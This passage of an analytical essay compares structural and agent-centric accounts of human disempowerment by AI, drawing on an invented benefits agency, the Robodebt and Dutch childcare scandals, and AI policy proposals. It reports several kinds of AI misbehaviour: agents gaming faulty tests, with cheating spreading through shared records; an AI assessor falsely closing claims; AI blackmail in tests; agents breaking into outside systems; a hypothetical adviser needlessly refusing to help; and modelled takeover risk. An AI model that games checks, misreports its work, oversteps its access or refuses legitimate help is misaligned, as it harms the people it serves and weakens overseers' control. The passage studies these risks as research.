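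Tests can still miss a great deal. Anthropic's checks before release did not show how badly Mythos 5 could behave, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Outsiders often depend on developers for evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much wider access, including to staff and transcripts, so that it can investigate the four break-ins.

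## Testing which model explains more

A minister who gives up on reforming the benefits agency would see the same thing whether the policy system had reported its estimates honestly or inflated them. To tell the structural and agent-centric models apart, an analyst needs questions whose answers depend on which model is used.

| Question | Structural model | Agent-centric model |
|---|---|---|
| Do people lose influence where the AI systems pass every alignment test? | Yes | No, unless the tests missed something |
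| When does influence fall? | As the institution comes to need fewer people | When an AI system starts to misbehave |
| Does replacing the AI system restore influence? | No, because the budgets, laws and missing expertise stay the same | Yes, if the new system is honest |
| Do institutions that use the same AI system lose the same amount? | No, those that kept their staff lose less | Yes, roughly |

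Alignment tests cannot fully settle which model explains more, because a faulty system can pass them. Anthropic's checks before release, for example, did not show how badly Claude Mythos 5 could behave. If a minister lost influence under a certified system, a supporter of the agent-centric model could always say the tests had missed something, so both sides would have to agree beforehand which tests count.

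Dates are more useful when the possible causes occur at different times. If ministers' reforms began to fail in the month the supplier installed a new version of the software, the new version is the more likely cause. If the reforms failed more often each year as officials left, while the software stayed the same, dependence on the software explains the decline better. Unfortunately, agencies tend to buy software and dismiss staff at about the same time.

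An agency could also replace its AI system with one from a developer that trains its systems differently, and see whether ministers' reforms start to succeed. If the new system were trained the same way, reforms might keep failing because it had the same fault.

The most informative comparison would vary both the staff and the AI system. Suppose 40 agencies each use one of two AI systems, and half the agencies using each system kept a few hundred officials. The invented figures below show the share of ministers' reforms that take effect within two years.

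| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Agency kept officials | 70% | 60% |
| Agency kept none | 30% | 20% |

In this example, keeping officials adds 40 percentage points whichever system an agency uses, while choosing System A adds only 10, so the structural model would explain more. Nobody has collected such figures. If somebody did, agencies that kept their officials might also be richer or have stronger unions, and either could explain part of the difference.

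### Robodebt

Real cases are messier, but two welfare scandals allow a partial test. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people it thought it had overpaid. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spread a person's income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits only in the other half while earning nothing, would appear to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

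The Robodebt software had no goals that could conflict with anyone's. The official inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described it as "extremely rigid", running on the same rules until people changed them. Welfare recipients still lost much of their ability to get a wrong decision corrected, so that kind of loss does not require AI misbehaviour.

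The timing also fits the structural model. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extracts from the inquiry's report. The department took people out of the process so that it could raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the finding that the early scheme calculated debts and notified people of them with "no meaningful human intervention". The inquiry called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. However, the department introduced a bad rule at the same time as it removed the officers. Officers who averaged incomes without checking payslips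 would have produced the same kind of false debts, though far fewer.

Better-behaved software would not have helped, because any program that applied the rule correctly would have raised the same debts. Pro Bono Australia reports that Deanna Amato learned of an alleged debt of A$2,754 only when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. The government had sent its letters to an old address. The scheme ended because the rule changed. A week before the court finalised its orders in November 2019, staff received an internal email instructing them to stop claiming debts based on averaged income.

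The structural model does well so far, but human misconduct may explain Robodebt better. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran for almost three more years. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about its legality, and IDM quotes the inquiry on dishonesty and collusion. Everybody at the invented agency acted lawfully, whereas some Australian officials could have behaved differently, which might have ended the scheme years earlier. Robodebt is therefore partly a case of human misconduct by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion, which depends on how much difference one actor could have made.

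The inquiry's remedies point to both people and institutions. Of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), two deal directly with automated decisions. Thirteen come from one chapter on government lawyers, and two of those would require departments to record their reasons for leaving legal advice in draft.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, families suffered even though officials stayed in the process. The tax authority's software picked out childcare benefit claims for checking and for years treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials handled the claims it picked out, and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority's treatment of families in December 2020, and the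 government resigned a month later.

This case is a problem for the structural model, because the authority depended on its officials, yet that dependence gave the families little protection. Dependence gives officials influence, but claimants benefit only if officials choose to apply a cruel rule slowly rather than with enthusiasm. The agent-centric model doesn't explain the case either, unless it counts humans as agents.

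Bircan and Özbilgin point out that the departments had to answer for what happened, but the public and the courts did not critically examine the AI systems. This makes it hard to say how much harm the software added to what the law and the officials would have caused anyway.

Both scandals are limited evidence about advanced AI. The software was too simple to deceive anyone, so neither case tests the main claim of the agent-centric model. We also know about these schemes because they went wrong, and a system that reduced people's influence without obvious errors would probably not have led to an inquiry.

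How the schemes ended is more relevant. Australian courts could act because averaging had no legal basis. A class action for some 648,000 people led to a A$112 million settlement, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, which the Federal Court of Australia (2021) approved in June 2021. Voters also helped, because the inquiry was an election promise, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the small model of repeated cycles, formal rights weaken as institutions stop needing people. In Australia those rights still worked, though slowly, but only one department had automated one task, and judges, lawyers and journalists were still doing their own jobs. Unlike averaging, the invented agency's disability test is lawful, so a court would have no reason to strike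 it down.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI systems sometimes misbehave because of the institution around them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with automatic tests, one of which accepted only a wrong answer. Agents were instructed not to write code to trick a test and to report any task they could not complete, so they could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

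When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put copies of Luna in teams with a shared record of each member's code. An automatic check labelled the code "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who later saw accepted cheating code in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

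An evaluator who tested Luna alone would have found it mostly honest. The model was the same in both settings, so the difference must come from the instructions and the record, which supports a structural explanation. But the choice of model matters too. In another experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

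In the invented table of agencies, the effects of staff and software can be added together. The effects of the record and the model cannot, because the record had a very large effect on GPT-4.1 and none on Claude Opus 5.5. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the record or the model explains more, just as it would be odd to ask whether a peanut or an allergy explains more of an allergic reaction.

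Acceptance also made the cheating harder to stop. When an honest teammate posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the check had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of them cheated.

Agents also carried the habit over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When fresh copies took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, so most of the difference disappeared. Replacing the agents would therefore work quite well if the new ones did not receive the old record.

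A benefits agency could easily keep such a record. Suppose one AI assessor marks a difficult claim as "withdrawn" to clear it before a deadline, and the payments computer accepts the entry. Thousands of other assessors consult past cases and find a method that works. No minister wanted this, and each assessor might have passed an honesty test. This would still fall far short of the minister losing control over policy, and Vaid's evidence covers only programming tasks, in most of which the experimenter had planted a cheat. Vaid also cites work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

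In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) blur the distinction between the two models in another way. They argue that AI systems that resort to blackmail in tests learned it from human writing, which is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and other bargains under pressure, and that the misbehaviour therefore reproduces human social structure. That may explain where the behaviour comes from, but AI systems that learned from much the same writing behaved very differently in Vaid's experiments, so later training evidently matters a great deal.

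### Developers who get used to warning signs

Organisations can also drift into releasing a dangerous AI system without anyone deciding to take the risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its seven astronauts. Engineers had found damage to the shuttle's rubber seals after earlier flights, but because each shuttle came back, managers gradually came to treat the damage as normal. On the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers who feared the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

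*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are drifting in the same way. It identifies four causes: pressure to release products, false confidence from earlier successes, divisions within a company that keep bad news from its leaders, and weak outside oversight. On oversight, it compares AI companies, which largely write and enforce their own safety policies, with Boeing, whose employees did much of the official safety work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. An organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because its people get used to warning signs.

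If Barkett and colleagues are right, the agent-centric chain has structural causes. An AI system with a harmful goal still does the damage, but competition explains why a company released it. Withdrawing that system would help only until the same pressure led the company to release another.

They chose three famous failures, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and acknowledge that these cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, which is a counterexample, at least for one release. The argument may fit the benefits agency better. Its managers automated one office after another, and each time nothing terrible happened, the next office became easier to approve.

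### Combining the two models

The illustrative calculations can show how much the two kinds of risk might add to each other. The chance of a takeover was 2 per cent in each cycle, which included a 20 per cent chance that nobody would stop an AI system that tried. That last figure should depend on how much influence people still have. A simple way to include this is to divide the chance of takeover by human influence, P, at the start of each cycle:

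p = 0.02/P

At P = 0.5, for example, the chance that nobody stops the system doubles to 40 per cent, and the chance of takeover doubles to 4 per cent.

In the structural model's basic version, P falls from 1 to 0.53 by the start of the tenth cycle, so the chance of takeover per cycle rises from 2 to 3.8 per cent. Over ten cycles the total risk is about 23 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if people had kept all their influence. Over twenty cycles it is about 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent. The 67 per cent is calculated with the chance of takeover capped at 10 per cent per cycle, its value when nobody can stop any attempt.

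Average influence after ten cycles is 0.36 in the combined model, against 0.46 with structural decline alone and 0.82 with takeover risk alone. Structural decline lowers influence more than takeover risk does, but only because of the speeds and chances we chose. A takeover risk of 10 per cent a cycle from the start would reverse the order.

Misbehaviour could also slow the structural decline, because an AI system that misbehaved in public might frighten people into keeping human staff. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Dividing by P leaves out this possible slowing, so it may make the combination look worse than it is.

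### What Archer's method adds to other structural accounts

Even if the structural model explains something, we may not need Archer to state it. Kulveit and colleagues made their argument without her four dates. But they describe systems that respond to people and shape them at the same time, which invites Archer's objection to Giddens that nobody can then say what came first.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) has the same difficulty. It sorts structural risks into three categories. In the first, existing arrangements lead to a danger from AI, as when competition pushes a company to release an unsafe system. In the second, AI changes the arrangements, as when social media algorithms polarise voters. The third consists of feedback loops, in which each change drives the next. Kilian admits that this sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

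An analyst studying a particular institution can solve much of the problem by dating events. At the benefits agency, the backlog came first, then the AI systems, then the spending law, and then the new minister's failure. The choice of starting date still affects the answer, since an analyst who began with the new minister would put the AI systems first, but others can see and dispute that choice.

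Archer's method also requires the analyst to name the groups involved, which a diagram can leave out. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a flowchart of gradual loss of control in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces workers, who then cannot afford to live. Chin notes that it is hard to intervene at the start because people want capable AI. A regulator could understand the flowchart in a minute, but it leaves out groups such as unions and finance ministries, so nobody in it resists, which was Jedlička's complaint about gradual scenarios. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart covers a single scenario and gives no probabilities.

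Robodebt shows why the groups matter. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A flowchart with an arrow from "appeal" to "correction" would have captured how individual debts were corrected but missed that the scheme continued. Recipients who appealed one at a time, as primary agents in Archer's sense, could get their own debts cancelled, while organised legal challenges threatened the rule itself. An analyst who asked in 2016 which groups could threaten the rule would have looked beyond the tribunals.

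The method can also help work out what a reversal would require. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative ones, such as the gradual collapse in the scenario that Jedlička criticises. In that scenario, set in 2040, harms make one another worse until some event brings society down. Kasirzadeh argues that such a process may pass a critical threshold but leaves estimating that threshold to later work, and without an estimate nobody can say how close a society is to the point of no return.

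Archer gives no threshold either, but her method leads the analyst to ask who would want to reverse a change and what they would need, such as a majority in parliament or two years to train officials. People can check those conditions. Kasirzadeh's account better explains how a slow process could end suddenly, which is easy to miss when comparing T1 with T4. But the process it describes ends in collapse, whereas people could lose their influence in a society that continues to prosper.

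One problem with using Archer is that the vocabulary is loose. Bircan and Özbilgin call the Dutch cases morphostasis, meaning that the old arrangements survived, but they also write that the systems made existing inequalities worse, which is a change. Other structural accounts have this problem too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of structural risks would have vague boundaries.

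A more serious problem is that the story is fitted to a known ending. It is easy to say now that organised litigation would defeat Robodebt, and the analyst can choose whether the cycle ends (T4) with the email of November 2019, the settlement of 2021 or the inquiry's report of 2023. A good historian would have recorded the same dates and groups without Archer's method. A test would be to give two analysts the same description of an agency that is about to automate, and give only one of them Archer's checklist. If that analyst did not predict better who would resist and who would win, Archer's vocabulary would not be worth learning.

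### The estimate that structural loss is ten times less likely

A structural model could explain its own scenarios well even if those scenarios rarely happen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates a loss of power by all humans, with alignment solved, as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The figure is a guess from what the author describes as very rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

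The reasons matter more than the number. The author expects humans to keep owning the capital and paying for culture. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most importantly, perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, these people would see their own loss of power coming, and the author thinks they could fairly easily agree to prevent it.

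The post then argues the opposite case, which its author finds more persuasive than expected. In this version, companies could build truthful AI but stop selling it, because customers prefer flattery and truthful systems make the company look bad. Eventually even the companies' owners have no honest adviser to warn them. The author still considers this unlikely, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it and employees would want honest systems for their own use.

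Kulveit's reply disputes that a few dozen people are in charge, arguing that the person at the top of a state or large company often serves the institution more than they control it. On culture, Kulveit notes that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can influence what the world's richest man thinks. The benefits agency fits the first point, since its minister cannot change the disability test. But this example does not show that a president and the heads of the largest AI companies would be equally constrained, because they could change budgets and laws that a benefits minister has to accept.

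The estimate also covers only the case in which all humans lose power. The post accepts that markets, competition and cultural change could disempower most people without anyone setting out to seize power, and describes this as much more plausible. The estimate is therefore not a reason to divide by ten the risk that ordinary voters and claimants will lose their influence.

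## Choosing interventions under each model

A government that has settled on a model of how people lose influence still has to decide what to pay for and what to forbid. An analyst can get from either model to a recommendation in four steps:

1. Name the cause, as the model describes it.
2. Find who can change that cause, and at which stage of the cycle they can do so most cheaply.
3. Ask what those people would lose by changing it.
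4. Check for side effects, including effects on the cause in the other model.

At the invented benefits agency, the structural cause is that nobody on the staff can check the AI systems' work or take it over. The managers could prevent this while they are still automating (T2 to T3) by keeping 300 officials. At £40,000 each, the officials would cost £12 million a year, or £3 for each of four million claimants. The managers would lose part of the saving they promised the finance ministry. The main side effect is that officials who know the rules can also catch a dishonest estimate.

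In the agent-centric model, the cause might be a policy system that learned to slant its advice because its supplier trained it on ministers' ratings. Only the supplier can retrain it, ideally before the agency signs the contract. Retraining would take the supplier time and might lose it the sale if ministers dislike frank advice. The side effect here is less welcome, because managers who trust the retrained system may dismiss their officials sooner.

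### Preventing misbehaviour

The illustrative takeover risk of 2 per cent per cycle is the product of four chances, so halving any one of them halves that risk and lowers the risk over ten cycles from 18 to just under 10 per cent. A developer should therefore start with whichever chance is easiest to reduce.

Alignment training reduces the chance that a system acquires an unintended goal, although developers may not notice a failure if the system recognises their tests. Testing before release lets developers withhold a faulty system before it can do harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests are most useful under realistic conditions, since the agents in Vaid's experiments mostly behaved honestly alone but cheated in teams. A benefits agency should therefore ask for test results from many copies of a system working on shared case files.

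Monitoring makes it more likely that somebody stops a system already in use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for American legislation, three of which concern testing and monitoring. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

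Amodei would also let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Eli Lifland (2026) supports all of this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still trust a government more than companies judging their own products.

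### Slowing the growth of capabilities

The other two principles concern speed. Slowing AI development gives developers more time to reduce the four chances, but does not by itself reduce any of them. In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data) by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve the model's alignment and security against theft. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to the journalist Hugo Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

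StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure the group considers slightly too low. Both could be right, because six weeks is a lot to concede to a rival, but Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company would reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon. The estimate covers only the delay, not how much safer the model will be when training starts.

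A waiting period would slow progress more. After training a model that advanced the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it for research on better models. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

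Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two.

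These figures also matter for the structural model, because the agency's officials do white-collar work. Even the longer wait would give them less than half a budget year, which would help only if someone had already planned how to use it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that Anthropic should stop AI development, and compares its offer to slow down to a driver going from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

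On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of a different kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to relax the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

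Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since outsiders could test whether people can monitor a model, but a company that sets its own threshold can also change it.

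Altman and Brockman come close to the structural argument at one point. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, alignment training is not enough. The benefits agency is a harder case for their proposal, though, because its AI systems need to be only somewhat better than its officials and so might never reach a threshold.

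### Who would slow down, and what they would lose

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Altman and Brockman wrote that this had "a real competitive cost". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure on companies and countries. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They fear loss of control over AI systems, but they describe competition as the obstacle, and that belongs in a structural model.

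Amodei hopes competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. In Archer's terms, recruits who never organised as a group change what employers stand to lose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts the strategy around it. Anthropic influences its rivals most when it leads, so it also gives them a reason to build superintelligence faster. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

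In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone equally. That is a reason to let somebody else write the rules, though it doesn't make them bad.

### Interventions against structural loss

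Kulveit and colleagues sort proposed responses to gradual disempowerment into four groups, and they list how to measure the responses' effectiveness as an open research question. The small model of repeated cycles can at least show what each group would have to change. In that model, influence after ten cycles was 0.46 without any intervention.

| Group | What it changes in the model | Influence after ten cycles | Influence in the long run |
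|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Nothing directly, but resistance (b) could start earlier | Depends on the response | Depends on the response |
| Limiting AI influence | Slower replacement (a falls from 0.3 to 0.15) | 0.73 | 0 |
| Strengthening human influence | People restrain replacement more (s rises from 0.8 to 0.9) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Strengthening human influence | Rights weaken more slowly (k falls from 0.2 to 0.1) | 0.55 | 0 |
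| Aligning whole systems | The formula for influence itself | Unknown | Possibly above 0 |

Measurement is valuable because people can act on the results. In the model, stopping replacement after five cycles instead of ten left people with more than twice as much influence. Kulveit and colleagues want indicators for single institutions and also early warnings of feedback between institutions, such as a record of how much lobbying AI systems do.

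The second group includes taxes on AI revenue, social norms against unaccountable AI, and laws that require human oversight of critical decisions or stop AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. If only some countries adopt limits, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

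The incentive to evade a tax on AI grows as AI gets cheaper. At the benefits agency, an AI system that does one official's work costs £35,000 and the official costs £40,000, so a tax of just over £5,000 would make the official cheaper. If the price of the AI system fell to £5,000, the tax would have to exceed £35,000, seven times the price. A supplier could then avoid more than £35,000 in tax on each system by persuading the tax authority that it was ordinary software.

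The finance ministry could start with a less costly measure, crediting the agency with the £12,000 in tax that each official returns to the state. An official would then cost the agency £28,000, less than the AI system. This corrects an accounting error and sacrifices nothing of value, so nobody gains much by evading it. It stops working once AI systems cost less than £28,000.

The third group of interventions gives people better means of control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. For example, giving claimants' representatives a vote on each new automation project would raise s, and writing the right of appeal into a constitution would lower k.

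None of the changes to a, s or k in the table stops the decline, even if a government makes them all at once, because human work never returns in the basic model. Aligning whole systems, the group of interventions that matters most in the long run, would mean building institutions that serve people whether or not the institutions need them. It is also the least developed group. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling vision of how to do it.

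### How redistribution can shift the burden

The most obvious response to falling wages is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This is the main case where Kulveit and colleagues expect a remedy to shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would no longer have taxes to withhold from the government, which could also stop paying their income.

Alaska is a mild example. The state has no personal income tax, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised the full amount, but the legislature paid only about half of it the next year.

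Alaskans could still vote and work, and they never depended on the Permanent Fund dividend for food. They also kept the dividend, which suggests that a payment to everyone creates a large group with a reason to defend it. If such a payment were most people's only income, they would have a stronger reason to defend it but less money to do it with.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. At the benefits agency, the same £40,000 could support someone without work or pay an official who reviews claims. The official's job protects human influence only if the agency would struggle without it. Otherwise, the state can stop paying the salary as easily as it can stop a benefit.

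### Which model the American bills fit

Three bills in Congress would regulate the most advanced AI, and all three fit the agent-centric model better than the structural one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026.

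- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. It denies a faulty system its opportunity.
- **The FRONTIER Act** mainly supports monitoring. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which required audits, incident reports and risk frameworks. Representative Lori Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three bills.
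- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. It would also let the government require slower growth in capabilities.

The obedient systems at the benefits agency would pass every evaluation and get every licence. Liability wouldn't help the minister either, because an accurate estimate gives no grounds to sue the supplier. The power to slow capability growth comes closest to a structural measure, since it would delay the point at which AI could replace officials.

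The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the current bills overrides stronger state laws. That leaves states free to experiment. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and existing liability to stay in place. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability alone gives companies too weak an incentive.

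To protect the agency's capacity, legislators would need to change laws on public staffing, budgets and tax. These laws regulate the organisation that uses AI rather than the company that develops it.

### Whether honest AI advisers would solve the problem

If developers solved alignment, people might need no structural interventions, because they could ask AI systems how to avoid losing control. The forum critic who rated a loss of power by all humans ten times less likely than a takeover expects people to ask an AI system what a new way of running a company or a government would lead to before they adopt it, and to choose something else if the answer is that they would lose all power.

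Shareholders and ministers want to keep their own power, so self-interest is enough to make them ask for advice, even if none of them is public-spirited. If a few organisations drifted away from human control anyway, everyone else's advisers would notice, and courts could deal with those organisations. The critic concedes that advice may not solve problems that require people to act together.

Kulveit responded by asking who would be consulting the AI systems. If leaders partly serve their institutions, the AI systems they consult may do so too. Kulveit imagined an AI adviser in a government's AI programme that confirms the user is losing influence and that only massive reform of the government would help. The adviser then declines to explain how to achieve this, because that might be illegal, and offers some mental health advice instead.

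AI systems might also be worse at this kind of problem than at work that companies pay for, since developers have more reason to train them for paid work. Seeking advice takes time, and if AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits a week for its human directors to think may fall behind.

Another participant illustrated the pressure with two teams of people and AI systems that compete for power. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must remain in charge. Team A wins because it has no such restriction, and its humans lose control. The critic asked why only one team could survive, and pointed out that humans can let an AI system make every decision and still own the profits. On that view, the restriction puts Team B at almost no disadvantage.

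Both sides place some hope in AI systems that represent individual people. The critic expects them to protect their users' interests within organisations, and the delegates in the third group of interventions would do much the same. It then matters in practice whom these systems serve. The disability charity could use such a delegate to design a cheaper reform for the benefits agency, but only if the delegate had access to the agency's rules and costs. The agency should publish both before it dismisses the economists who understand them.

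The critic's argument is most convincing when applied to people who can act on what they learn. A minister who asked during automation would have heard that keeping 300 officials was an inexpensive safeguard. The new minister gets an equally honest answer at T4, but by then reform costs far more. Honest advice prevents mistakes made in ignorance, but it does much less when people already know what they want and the burden would fall on someone else.

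### Whether better alignment strengthens whoever commands the systems

Alignment may also make some people too powerful. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI may seize power if it does not share its operators' goals, but operators could use an aligned AGI to seize power themselves. This second danger depends on alignment having largely succeeded, because a would-be dictator needs a system that follows orders.

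Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think researchers could, in principle, find alignment methods that reduce the risk of misalignment without making misuse more likely. But they argue that many current methods, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They consider good governance especially important, along with technical methods that keep AI systems within limits.

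An AI system could be designed to obey the law rather than whoever holds office. If a minister ordered the benefits agency to stop payments in districts that had voted for the opposition, the system would refuse, as many human officials would. But a government with a majority could make a cruel order lawful, and the system would then carry it out immediately, whereas human officials might still resist by working slowly or talking to a newspaper.

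Leaving AI systems misaligned would be a poor remedy, because a system that ignores a dictator may ignore everybody else too. A government should instead consider what to do alongside alignment. In the combined model of structural decline and takeover risk, which uses invented numbers, average influence after ten cycles was 0.36. If better alignment halves the chance of takeover, average influence rises to 0.41. But if managers also trust the improved systems more and replace people faster, raising a from 0.3 to 0.4, average influence falls to 0.28. An increase in a to only about 0.34 would cancel the benefit of better alignment.

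Misuse and structural loss are different problems, since misuse requires somebody with a harmful aim and nobody at the agency has one. But keeping officials who can do part of the work is a remedy for both. These officials can refuse a dictator's order, and they can also give a well-meaning minister another way to get something done.

### Recommendations for the benefits agency

The two models conflict mainly over obedience and standardisation. An analyst worried about misbehaviour wants AI systems that never override their operators, while one worried about dependence wants somebody in the agency to be able to object. The first would also rather check one system thoroughly than ten superficially, but the second wants each department to be able to change its system without rebuilding the others. The agency could begin with the measures that both analysts would support, since these are useful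 whichever model is right.

| Measure | Agent-centric model | Structural model | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
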